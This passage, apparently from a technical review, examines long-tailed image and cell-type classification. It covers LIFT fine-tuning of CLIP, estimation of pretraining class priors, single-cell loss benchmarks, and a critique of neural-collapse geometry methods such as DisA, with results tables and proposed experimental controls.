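| All parameters, LIFT's learning rate | 86.0 | 43.4 | 42.6 |
| LIFT | 88.9 | 71.5 | 17.4 |

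At its best learning rate, full fine-tuning had a smaller gap than training the last layer alone, but it recognised far fewer of the tail images it had trained on, so part of its problem was failing to fit the tail. At LIFT's learning rate, it fitted the tail better but did even worse on new images, which is clear overfitting.

### How LIFT works

LIFT freezes the pretrained weights and adds a small module to each of the image encoder's 12 blocks. The best version, AdaptFormer, adds this to a block's output:

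s × ReLU(LN(X) W_down) W_up

Here X is an intermediate representation inside the block. LN normalises it, W_down compresses it (from 768 numbers to 32 on ImageNet-LT), ReLU replaces negative values with zero, W_up expands the result, and s is a learned scale. Together, the modules have 0.62 million parameters, compared with about 86 million in the encoder.

The choice of module matters less than its size. Tail recall on ImageNet-LT was still 72.2% when the researchers instead updated an arbitrary small share of the entries in each weight matrix.

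LIFT computes its logits from cosines and starts each classifier vector at CLIP's text features for the class name. At test time it averages the logits over five crops of each image. The next table adds the parts one at a time:

| Test recall (%) | ImageNet-LT: head / tail | Places-LT: head / tail |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only, ordinary loss | 82.6 / 13.8 | 53.6 / 7.5 |
| Add small modules | 84.7 / 33.7 | 55.6 / 16.4 |
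| Add Balanced Softmax | 79.7 / 61.7 | 50.6 / 40.5 |
| Add text initialisation | 80.2 / 71.5 | 51.3 / 50.5 |
| Add five crops | 81.3 / 73.4 | 51.7 / 50.9 |

Balanced Softmax brought the largest tail gain on both datasets, so good pretrained features do not remove the need for a prior correction.

*LIFT+* (Shi, Wei and Li, 2025) is an extension that mainly makes training faster. It drops flipping and stretching from the image augmentation and lets the random crops grow towards the whole image as training proceeds. Training then needs five passes through ImageNet-LT or Places-LT instead of ten, and 15 through iNaturalist instead of 20. Accuracy hardly changed, at 78.3% on ImageNet-LT, 52.1% on Places-LT and 80.5% on iNaturalist.

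The choice of pretrained model made more difference. A larger CLIP model reached 83.1% on ImageNet-LT and 84.9% on iNaturalist, where its zero-shot accuracy was only 5.8%. A model pretrained on ImageNet-21K, a larger collection of labelled photographs, did better than the CLIP model of the same size on iNaturalist (82.1%) but worse on Places-LT (49.0%).

*Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) argues that such results are not progress in long-tailed learning, because CLIP's pretraining data already included many examples of the benchmarks' rare classes. This is a fair objection to comparing LIFT with networks trained from scratch, but it doesn't affect comparisons between ways of fine-tuning the same model, or matter to someone who just needs an accurate classifier.

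### Pretraining data are imbalanced too

The same objection describes CLIP's pretraining data as balanced, which seems wrong. *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* (2024) found that T-shirts and mobile phones are common in web data, while barn spiders and many fungi are rare. But CLIP's accuracy on a class correlated only weakly with how common the class was.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) instead reports a log-linear trend, in which each tenfold increase in a concept's frequency raises performance by about the same amount. Both findings can be true if frequency predicts the average accuracy over many classes but not the accuracy of any one class. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) found a log-linear trend after averaging ImageNet classes in groups of 40. Its method, which samples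 rare concepts more often during pretraining, outperformed an existing method on those concepts with half as many training samples and lost almost no performance on common ones.

For models that generate text about images, a further source of imbalance is the instruction-tuning data, the examples that teach them to follow requests. In one count by token, *From Head to Tail* (2025) classed 98.7% of distinct entities as tail entities, and these made up 10% of the data.

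### Estimating the pretraining frequencies

Users of a pretrained model usually cannot count the examples of each class in its training data. *Generalized Logit Adjustment* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2023) estimates the class frequencies from the model's predictions on labelled images from the new task.

Let q_c be the unknown pretraining prior of class c. Their first method searches for the values of q that give the fewest errors on balanced data when the model predicts with z_c − log q_c. The second method, from a later extension of the paper, uses average probabilities. Let P_ij be the average probability that the model gives class i on images of class j. If the model is calibrated on its pretraining data and only the class priors have changed, then

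q_i = Σ_j P_ij q_j

This resembles the confusion-matrix equation for estimating new class frequencies, but the unknown priors appear on both sides. The method starts with equal priors and repeatedly multiplies them by the matrix P until they stop changing.

Suppose a model gives "cat" an average probability of 0.9 on cats and 0.3 on leopards. Then q_cat = 0.9 q_cat + 0.3 (1 − q_cat), so q_cat is 0.75. Averaging the predictions over equal numbers of cats and leopards would give 0.6, which is too low.

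Generalized Logit Adjustment then combines the zero-shot and fine-tuned models, after removing the priors from both:

(fine-tuned logit − log π_c) + (zero-shot logit − log q_c)

Zhu and colleagues prove that this is the best combination for a balanced test if the two models' outputs are independent given the true class. That is a strong assumption for two versions of the same network. They tested the method on ImageNet-LT with a ResNet-50 version of CLIP:

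| Test recall (%) | Head | Tail | All classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning, ordinary loss | 75.5 | 36.2 | 60.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, Balanced Softmax | 71.2 | 56.8 | 65.1 |
| WiSE-FT | 70.7 | 61.1 | 66.7 |
| Generalized Logit Adjustment | 72.1 | 63.4 | 68.2 |

WiSE-FT combines the weights of the fine-tuned and zero-shot models but doesn't remove the pretraining bias. It still improved on Balanced Softmax, so much of the new method's tail gain may come from keeping the zero-shot model's knowledge. A more direct test of bias removal took the estimated priors out of zero-shot models without combining them with fine-tuned models. With 16 labelled images per class, this raised average accuracy on 11 datasets from 59.1% to 62.0%.

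On the full, balanced ImageNet, zero-shot recall was 78.0% for the third of classes with the highest estimated pretraining frequencies and 57.2% for the lowest third. This gap probably overstates the effect of pretraining frequency, because the estimates come from the model's predictions. A class that the model rarely predicts gets both a low estimated frequency and low recall.

The priors should also come from images like those the model will classify. On 400 sketches of eight kinds of animal, zero-shot accuracy was 92.25%. Removing priors estimated from sketches raised it to 93.00%, a difference of only three images. Removing priors estimated from the pretraining data as a whole lowered it to 89.50%.

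### Loss functions for single-cell models

Biologists use foundation models to identify a cell's type from the activity of its genes. Dong and Zhong (2026), in *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, fine-tuned three such models (scGPT, scBERT and Geneformer) on three datasets with six losses and three random seeds, a total of 162 runs. They called a cell type rare if it made up less than 5% of the training data, and left every loss at its default settings. The table averages their results over the datasets:

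| | Recall on rare classes (%) | Change in macro F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 63.9 | – |
| Inverse-frequency weights | 69.8 | +2.6 |
| Class-balanced loss | 69.3 | +2.6 |
| Focal loss | 64.5 | +0.2 |
| LDAM | 67.9 | +2.2 |
| Logit-adjusted loss | 69.4 | −1.6 |

(Focal loss gives less weight to examples that the model already classifies confidently.)

Outside the rare classes, the choice of loss changed average precision by at most 1.1 points and recall by at most 2.1. For rare classes, it changed average precision by up to 10.6 points and recall by up to 5.9. The class-balanced loss raised precision by 3.1 points and recall by 5.4. Logit adjustment raised recall by a similar amount but had the lowest precision of the six losses.

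This loss of precision is expected, because the cell test sets were also imbalanced, and one of the three had the same class proportions as its training set. Correcting for the true test frequencies instead of assuming equal ones would probably recover some precision, but the benchmark did not include this correction.

Among 19 rare classes, those with fewer training cells gained more from changing the loss (the correlation between log class size and F1 gain was −0.77). Some of this may be noise, because Dong and Zhong used the best of the six losses for each class. That exaggerates the gains more for very small classes, whose scores vary more.

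Two cell types with only three training examples each had average F1 scores near zero with every loss. A linear classifier fitted to the frozen features scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on them. Dong and Zhong take this as evidence that the losses leave useful information in the features unused. But the linear classifier was trained on cells from the test set, which had 34 and 82 examples of these types. With five-fold cross-validation, it trained on about 27 and 66 examples instead of three, so the comparison doesn't show whether the near-zero scores came from the losses or from too little data.

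### Which choices still matter

A small update is a good default when the pretrained features already suit the task, but freezing the main network does not solve the imbalance by itself. *Cluster-Aware Neural Collapse Prompt Tuning for Long-Tailed Generalization of Vision-Language Models* (2026) notes that prompt tuning, which trains only a few extra input vectors, still tends to overfit head classes and underfit tail classes. LIFT remains a standard comparison, for example in *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026).

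The initialization of the last layer matters mainly for rare classes. In LIFT on ImageNet-LT, tail recall was 63.2% when the classifier vectors were initialized randomly, 69.4% with class means and 73.4% with text features, while head recall stayed at about 81%. Class means are the natural choice for models without a text encoder. If the text encoder has not learned a class name, a description can help. Descriptions without the names gave a tail recall of 68.2%.

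The best prior correction depends on how the model will be evaluated. On the balanced ImageNet-LT test, LIFT's tail recall was 73.4% with Balanced Softmax, 63.5% with the class-balanced loss and 33.4% with LDAM, below the 42.1% with ordinary cross-entropy. The class-balanced loss and LDAM did better on the single-cell benchmark because it also counted precision on imbalanced data.

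## Testing whether feature geometry is what helps

Methods that arrange the classes evenly in feature space often beat plain cross-entropy. But most of them also change the loss, the class weights or the image augmentation, so the arrangement may not deserve the credit. Liu and colleagues and Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Distribution Alignment Optimization through Neural Collapse for Long-tailed Classification*, argue for geometry in much the same way. Their case rests on four premises:

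1. Training on balanced data produces an even arrangement of the classes, an ETF.
2. Imbalance distorts this arrangement at the ratios found in practice.
3. The distortion causes the errors on rare classes.
4. Restoring the arrangement on training images also restores it on new images.

If any of these fails, an imposed ETF might still raise accuracy, but for some other reason.

### Balanced training and the even arrangement

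The first premise holds well for training images if training is long enough. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on balanced CIFAR-100 for 800 passes through the data. The cosines between classifier vectors and the means of other classes averaged −0.0101, the ETF value for 100 classes, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

Networks in ordinary use are further from an ETF, and some cannot form one at all. The standard ResNet-32 for CIFAR images has 64 features, but an ETF of 100 classes needs at least 99 dimensions. Gao and colleagues describe this limit as an open problem for methods like theirs.

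An even arrangement could also be a by-product of balanced training rather than the reason for its accuracy. Yang and colleagues fixed the last layer as an ETF on balanced CIFAR-10 and got 92.6% with cross-entropy and 92.9% with their squared loss, against 93.4% for a learned layer. The lack of a gain fits the argument, since balanced data leave little distortion to repair. But the fixed layer with squared loss gained 0.6 to 0.8 points on a set of 200 bird species with about 30 training photographs each. Imbalance cannot explain that gain, so the method must have some other benefit.

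### Distortion at realistic ratios

Li and colleagues also trained networks with the ordinary average over all images. As the imbalance factor rose from 1 to 10, 50 and 100, the angles between classes became more uneven and varied with class size. Class imbalance therefore distorts the arrangement at the imbalance ratios used in common benchmarks, although complete minority collapse is unlikely at those ratios. Visual similarity between classes also causes some of the unevenness.

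### Does the distortion cause the errors?

Much of the error on rare classes comes from the class priors. Correcting a finished network for them raised tail recall on ImageNet-LT from 9% to 28% without changing the network's feature geometry. Geometry can explain at most part of the remaining error, because some of it comes from the shortage of examples.

Crowded classifier vectors need not do any harm, either. The uneven arrangement that theory predicts for weak penalties gives every training example the same margin, so it costs nothing on the training images. Any harm must appear on new images, whose features land some distance from their class mean. How far they can stray before the network misclassifies them depends on the distance from the class mean to the boundary:

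distance = margin / ‖w_a − w_b‖

where w_a and w_b are the classifier vectors of the two classes. Dividing this distance by the length of the class mean gives the sine of the angle between the class mean and the boundary. For the earlier example of ten classes, five of them rare, with an imbalance factor of 100, the angles are:

| From the mean of | To the boundary with | ETF | Uneven arrangement |
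|---|---|---|---|
| A common class | Another common class | 48° | 47° |
| A rare class | Another rare class | 48° | 52° |
| A common class | A rare class | 48° | 73° |
| A rare class | A common class | 48° | 19° |

The classifier vectors of the rare classes are only 70 degrees apart, but the boundary between two rare classes is slightly further from each class than in an ETF. The boundary between a rare class and a common one is the weak one.

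Even there, the harm depends on how new images scatter around their class means. That boundary lies midway between the two class means in absolute distance, and the angle on the rare side is small only because the rare class mean is 2.9 times as long. If new images scatter by the same distance in every class, the rare class is at no disadvantage, but if the scatter grows in proportion to feature length, many rare images will cross into common classes.

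Real networks may be less lopsided. Peng and colleagues measured length ratios of 1.13 to 1.49. If two class means are at right angles and the boundary is still midway, those ratios would put the boundary about 34 to 42 degrees from the rare class.

*Space Alignment Matters* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2025) argues that methods for restoring an ETF overlook a different geometric problem, a pronounced misalignment between features and classifier vectors. It analyses the harm this does using the rate at which the probability of error can shrink. It also tests three ways of aligning the two, which improved results on CIFAR-10-LT, CIFAR-100-LT and ImageNet-LT when added to existing methods. If the paper is right, geometry does matter for accuracy, but evenly spaced vectors would not be enough on their own.

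### Class weights and the ETF

Two results on class weights bear on the third premise. Li and colleagues proved that a loss averaged class by class, which is equivalent to weighting by inverse frequency, is lowest when the classes form an ETF. But Zhao and Thrampoulidis cite experiments and theory in which such weights often do little to raise rare-class accuracy if training continues to convergence. The weights help more when training stops early.

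If the weights helped by producing an ETF, they should help most late in training, when the network is closest to the optimum. The evidence suggests that they help less at that stage, which counts against the idea that rare classes need an ETF.

It does not refute the idea, because the proof covers networks with fixed-length vectors, in which the weights keep their effect. An ordinary network may never reach an ETF, and if it doesn't, its poor recall on rare classes is not evidence of what an ETF would do.

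The networks that Li and colleagues trained on long-tailed data came close to an ETF on the training images. To test whether the ETF helped, one could compare these networks' test recall on rare classes with that of networks trained for just as long without the weights, after correcting both for class priors.

The proof cannot show whether feature geometry is what helps, because it does not depend on what the images look like. Its optimum is the same whether a class has 5 training images or 5,000. Real networks recognise new images far better with 5,000, so something outside the theorem must account for the difference.

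The best evidence that feature geometry affects accuracy is a correlation. Yang and colleagues tested their fixed layer with two types of network on four datasets. The layer brought features and classifier vectors into closer alignment in six of the eight combinations, and it improved accuracy on average in only those six. This suggests a causal link, but a network that trained poorly for some other reason could also fail to improve on both measures.

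### Training features and test features

If the features of every test image landed exactly on the point where the training features of its class had collapsed, the network would classify every test image correctly. Networks trained from scratch on ImageNet-LT misclassify most tail images, so their test features do not all collapse this way. The fourth premise can therefore hold only in a weaker form, in which a more even arrangement of the training features brings test features closer to the point for their class.

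In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran tested this link across several datasets and network types. Training features collapsed reliably in many settings, but test features did not. Stronger collapse on the training images sometimes went with worse performance, both on new images from the same dataset and on another task that reused the features. They conclude that neural collapse is mainly an optimisation phenomenon and may have limited relevance to generalisation.

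The mismatch is probably larger for rare classes, which those experiments did not study. Ye and colleagues reported in 2020 that the features of rare classes drift between training and test. *Dual Compensation Residual Networks for Class Imbalanced Learning* (2023) also found that the fewer training images a class had, the further its average test feature lay from its average training feature. Test features of rare classes tended to drift towards similar common classes, often several at once, and the uneven arrangement leaves rare classes the least room in that direction.

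Part of the distance is sampling error. The average of n feature vectors typically misses the true class mean by the spread of the class divided by √n. That is 45% of the spread with 5 images and 4.5% with 500, so the distance would be larger for rare classes even if the network treated training and test images alike. But sampling error does not explain a consistent drift towards head classes. To separate sampling error from the effect of training, one could train on five images of a class, hold out five others, and compare each group's average with that of a large test set. Any extra distance for the training images would come from training.

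Yang and colleagues provide the main opposing evidence. They measured the angles between class means for both training and test images on CIFAR-100-LT with an imbalance factor of 50. The angles varied much less between pairs of classes with the fixed ETF and squared loss than with a learned last layer. Evenness can therefore carry over to the average test features of each class.

Test accuracy rose much less at this imbalance factor, from 48.1% with ordinary training to 50.4% with the method. An average over 100 test images does not show how widely they scatter, and this scatter puts individual images on the wrong side of a boundary.

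### A comparison on ImageNet-LT

Zhu and colleagues compared several kinds of methods on ImageNet-LT with a ResNet-50. The table gives test recall (%). BCL is balanced contrastive learning, and DisA is the method of Gao and colleagues.

| | Passes through the data | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 200 | 66.0 | 38.1 | 8.8 | 44.9 |
| Logit adjustment after training | 200 | 61.4 | 47.6 | 28.2 | 50.3 |
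| LDAM | 200 | 64.4 | 46.9 | 25.6 | 50.7 |
| Balanced Softmax | 200 | 62.1 | 48.4 | 29.4 | 51.1 |
| Balanced Softmax, tuned coefficient | 200 | 61.1 | 49.2 | 32.9 | 51.6 |
| BCL with Balanced Softmax | 90 | 66.0 | 53.9 | 36.3 | 56.2 |
| BCL, tuned coefficient | 90 | 64.6 | 54.4 | 39.9 | 56.3 |
| DisA | 200 | 67.7 | 38.6 | 7.3 | 44.8 |

Balanced Contrastive Learning (BCL) beat Balanced Softmax by 7 points on tail classes and by 4 on head classes. A stronger prior correction normally raises tail recall but lowers head recall, so a gain in both suggests that BCL learned better features.

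It is unclear whether an even arrangement made them better, because BCL adds a second training objective and stronger image augmentation, and it followed a different training schedule. BCL made fewer passes through the data, but it may still have received more training, since contrastive methods usually process several altered copies of each image per pass. A Balanced Softmax run with BCL's augmentation and schedule would be a better control.

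The prior correction still mattered after contrastive training. Tuning its coefficient raised BCL's tail recall by another 3.6 points, about half of BCL's lead over Balanced Softmax. Only the two Balanced Softmax rows without BCL are averages over five runs.

### How DisA got its weak score

DisA's tail recall in the table is below that of ordinary softmax, but this may not count against geometric methods, because the score is for DisA combined with plain cross-entropy, without any correction for class frequencies. Zhu and colleagues copied the score from the original paper because they had no code for running DisA on this dataset.

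DisA is a penalty that can be added to almost any loss. It grows with how far the feature vectors in a batch, taken as a set, would have to move to match the vectors of an ETF. Gao and colleagues added it to several methods on ImageNet-LT. For each row below, they ran the baseline themselves with Mixup and averaged the DisA scores over three seeds.

| Test recall (%), before → after adding DisA | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
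|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 68.4 → 67.7 | 37.8 → 38.6 | 4.8 → 7.3 | 44.3 → 44.8 |
| Fixed ETF, squared loss | 66.8 → 65.2 | 37.5 → 39.9 | 10.6 → 12.8 | 44.5 → 45.3 |
| Cross-entropy, deferred class weights | 53.8 → 64.4 | 47.4 → 51.4 | 28.8 → 27.7 | 47.1 → 53.2 |
| Liu and colleagues' penalties, deferred weights | 66.4 → 67.6 | 48.5 → 49.2 | 28.7 → 31.6 | 52.7 → 53.9 |

(The last row uses a ResNeXt-50, the others a ResNet-50.)

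With cross-entropy, DisA raised tail recall by 2.5 points, a small gain that the copied score doesn't show. Its 7.3% is below the 29.4% of Balanced Softmax mostly because cross-entropy lacks the prior correction.

The larger gains were on head classes, although the geometric argument predicts them on tail classes. With deferred class weights, overall accuracy rose by 6 points, but head classes gained almost 11 points while tail classes lost 1. When Gao and colleagues added DisA to Liu and colleagues' full method, which also retrains the last layer, tail recall fell from 35.4% to 33.0%. The 35.4% baseline came from the earlier paper, so differences in training may explain the drop.

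On CIFAR-100-LT, DisA's gains shrank as the imbalance grew. If they came from repairing distorted geometry, they should have grown, because greater imbalance leaves more distortion to repair. Adding DisA to LDAM with deferred weights gained 5.8 points at an imbalance factor of 10, 3.7 at 50, 2.0 at 100 and 1.9 at 200. On CIFAR-10-LT, the gains at the same factors were 0.1, 2.1, 1.6 and 0.9 points, with no clear trend.

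DisA may not pull each image towards its own class. Its formula gives every ETF vector an equal share of the batch's total weight. With 128 images in a batch and 1,000 classes, an image can therefore send at most 13% of its weight to the vector for its own class, and the rest must go to other classes. Unless the code departs from the formula, DisA on ImageNet-LT is more likely to spread the features out in general than to align each class with its vector.

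### What a fair test needs

A fair test needs strong controls, because it is easy to attribute gains to geometry when they come from correcting for class frequencies. One control is Balanced Softmax with its coefficient tuned on validation data. Another is retraining the last layer on the same features, which Terven and colleagues recommend as a check before attributing gains on rare classes to anything more complex. All methods should use the same network, augmentation, weight decay and amount of compute, and be tuned with equal effort.

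At least one pair of runs should differ only in geometry. For example, both could use Balanced Softmax and unit-length vectors, with a learned last layer in one run and a fixed ETF in the other. A third run with fixed but unevenly spaced vectors would separate the effect of even spacing from the effect of not training the last layer. The uneven vectors would have to be chosen deliberately, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are already close to an ETF.

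Researchers should then measure the angles and the within-class spread on both training and held-out images. Otherwise, a failed run could mean either that geometry does not matter or that the method did not change it.

Running several seeds is essential because tail recall varies a good deal between runs. Zhu and colleagues found a standard deviation of 0.9 points over five runs of Balanced Softmax on ImageNet-LT. If the other method in a comparison varies as much, a difference in tail recall has to exceed about 1.3 points to be statistically significant with five runs each, and about 2 points with three. By that standard, the tail gains in the DisA table are barely distinguishable from noise.

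Finally, head and tail recall should be considered together. Running each method with several prior coefficients gives a curve of tail recall against head recall. A method has better features than another if it recognises more tail images at the same head recall. If it only moves along the other method's curve, changing that method's coefficient would have had the same effect.

### The closest published tests

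None of the ablations described above meets all of these conditions. The one that comes closest to changing only the geometry is by Yang and colleagues, who replaced a learned last layer with a fixed ETF and kept cross-entropy, using three seeds. Gao and colleagues later ran the fixed layer on CIFAR-100-LT. The table gives the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points, at each imbalance factor:

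| | 200 | 100 | 50 | 10 | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, without Mixup | −5.7 | +1.9 | +2.4 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| CIFAR-10, with Mixup | −6.7 | −5.8 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100, with Mixup | −3.3 | −3.0 | −4.0 | +2.2 | – |

(Most of the CIFAR-100 baselines come from Yang and colleagues, so that row is less closely matched.)

Fixing the last layer as an ETF lowered accuracy in 11 of the 14 comparisons. The drop was often largest under severe imbalance, where the ETF should have helped most. These runs did not correct for class priors, so they show only that an evenly spaced last layer is not enough by itself to reliably raise overall accuracy. The scores cover all classes together, so the effect on rare classes is unknown.

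DisA's ablations give separate results for each group of classes but do not include a tuned prior correction. Terven and colleagues have better controls because they compare every variant with last-layer retraining on the same features, but they tested artificial points near the boundaries, not an even arrangement.

Liu and colleagues report the most favourable result. Their two penalties raised overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT by about 2 points when the runs with and without them both used logit adjustment, so the prior correction cannot explain the gain. But only one of the penalties widens the angles between classes. Repeating the comparison with that penalty alone, and reporting head and tail recall over five seeds, would come close to a direct test of whether even spacing helps.
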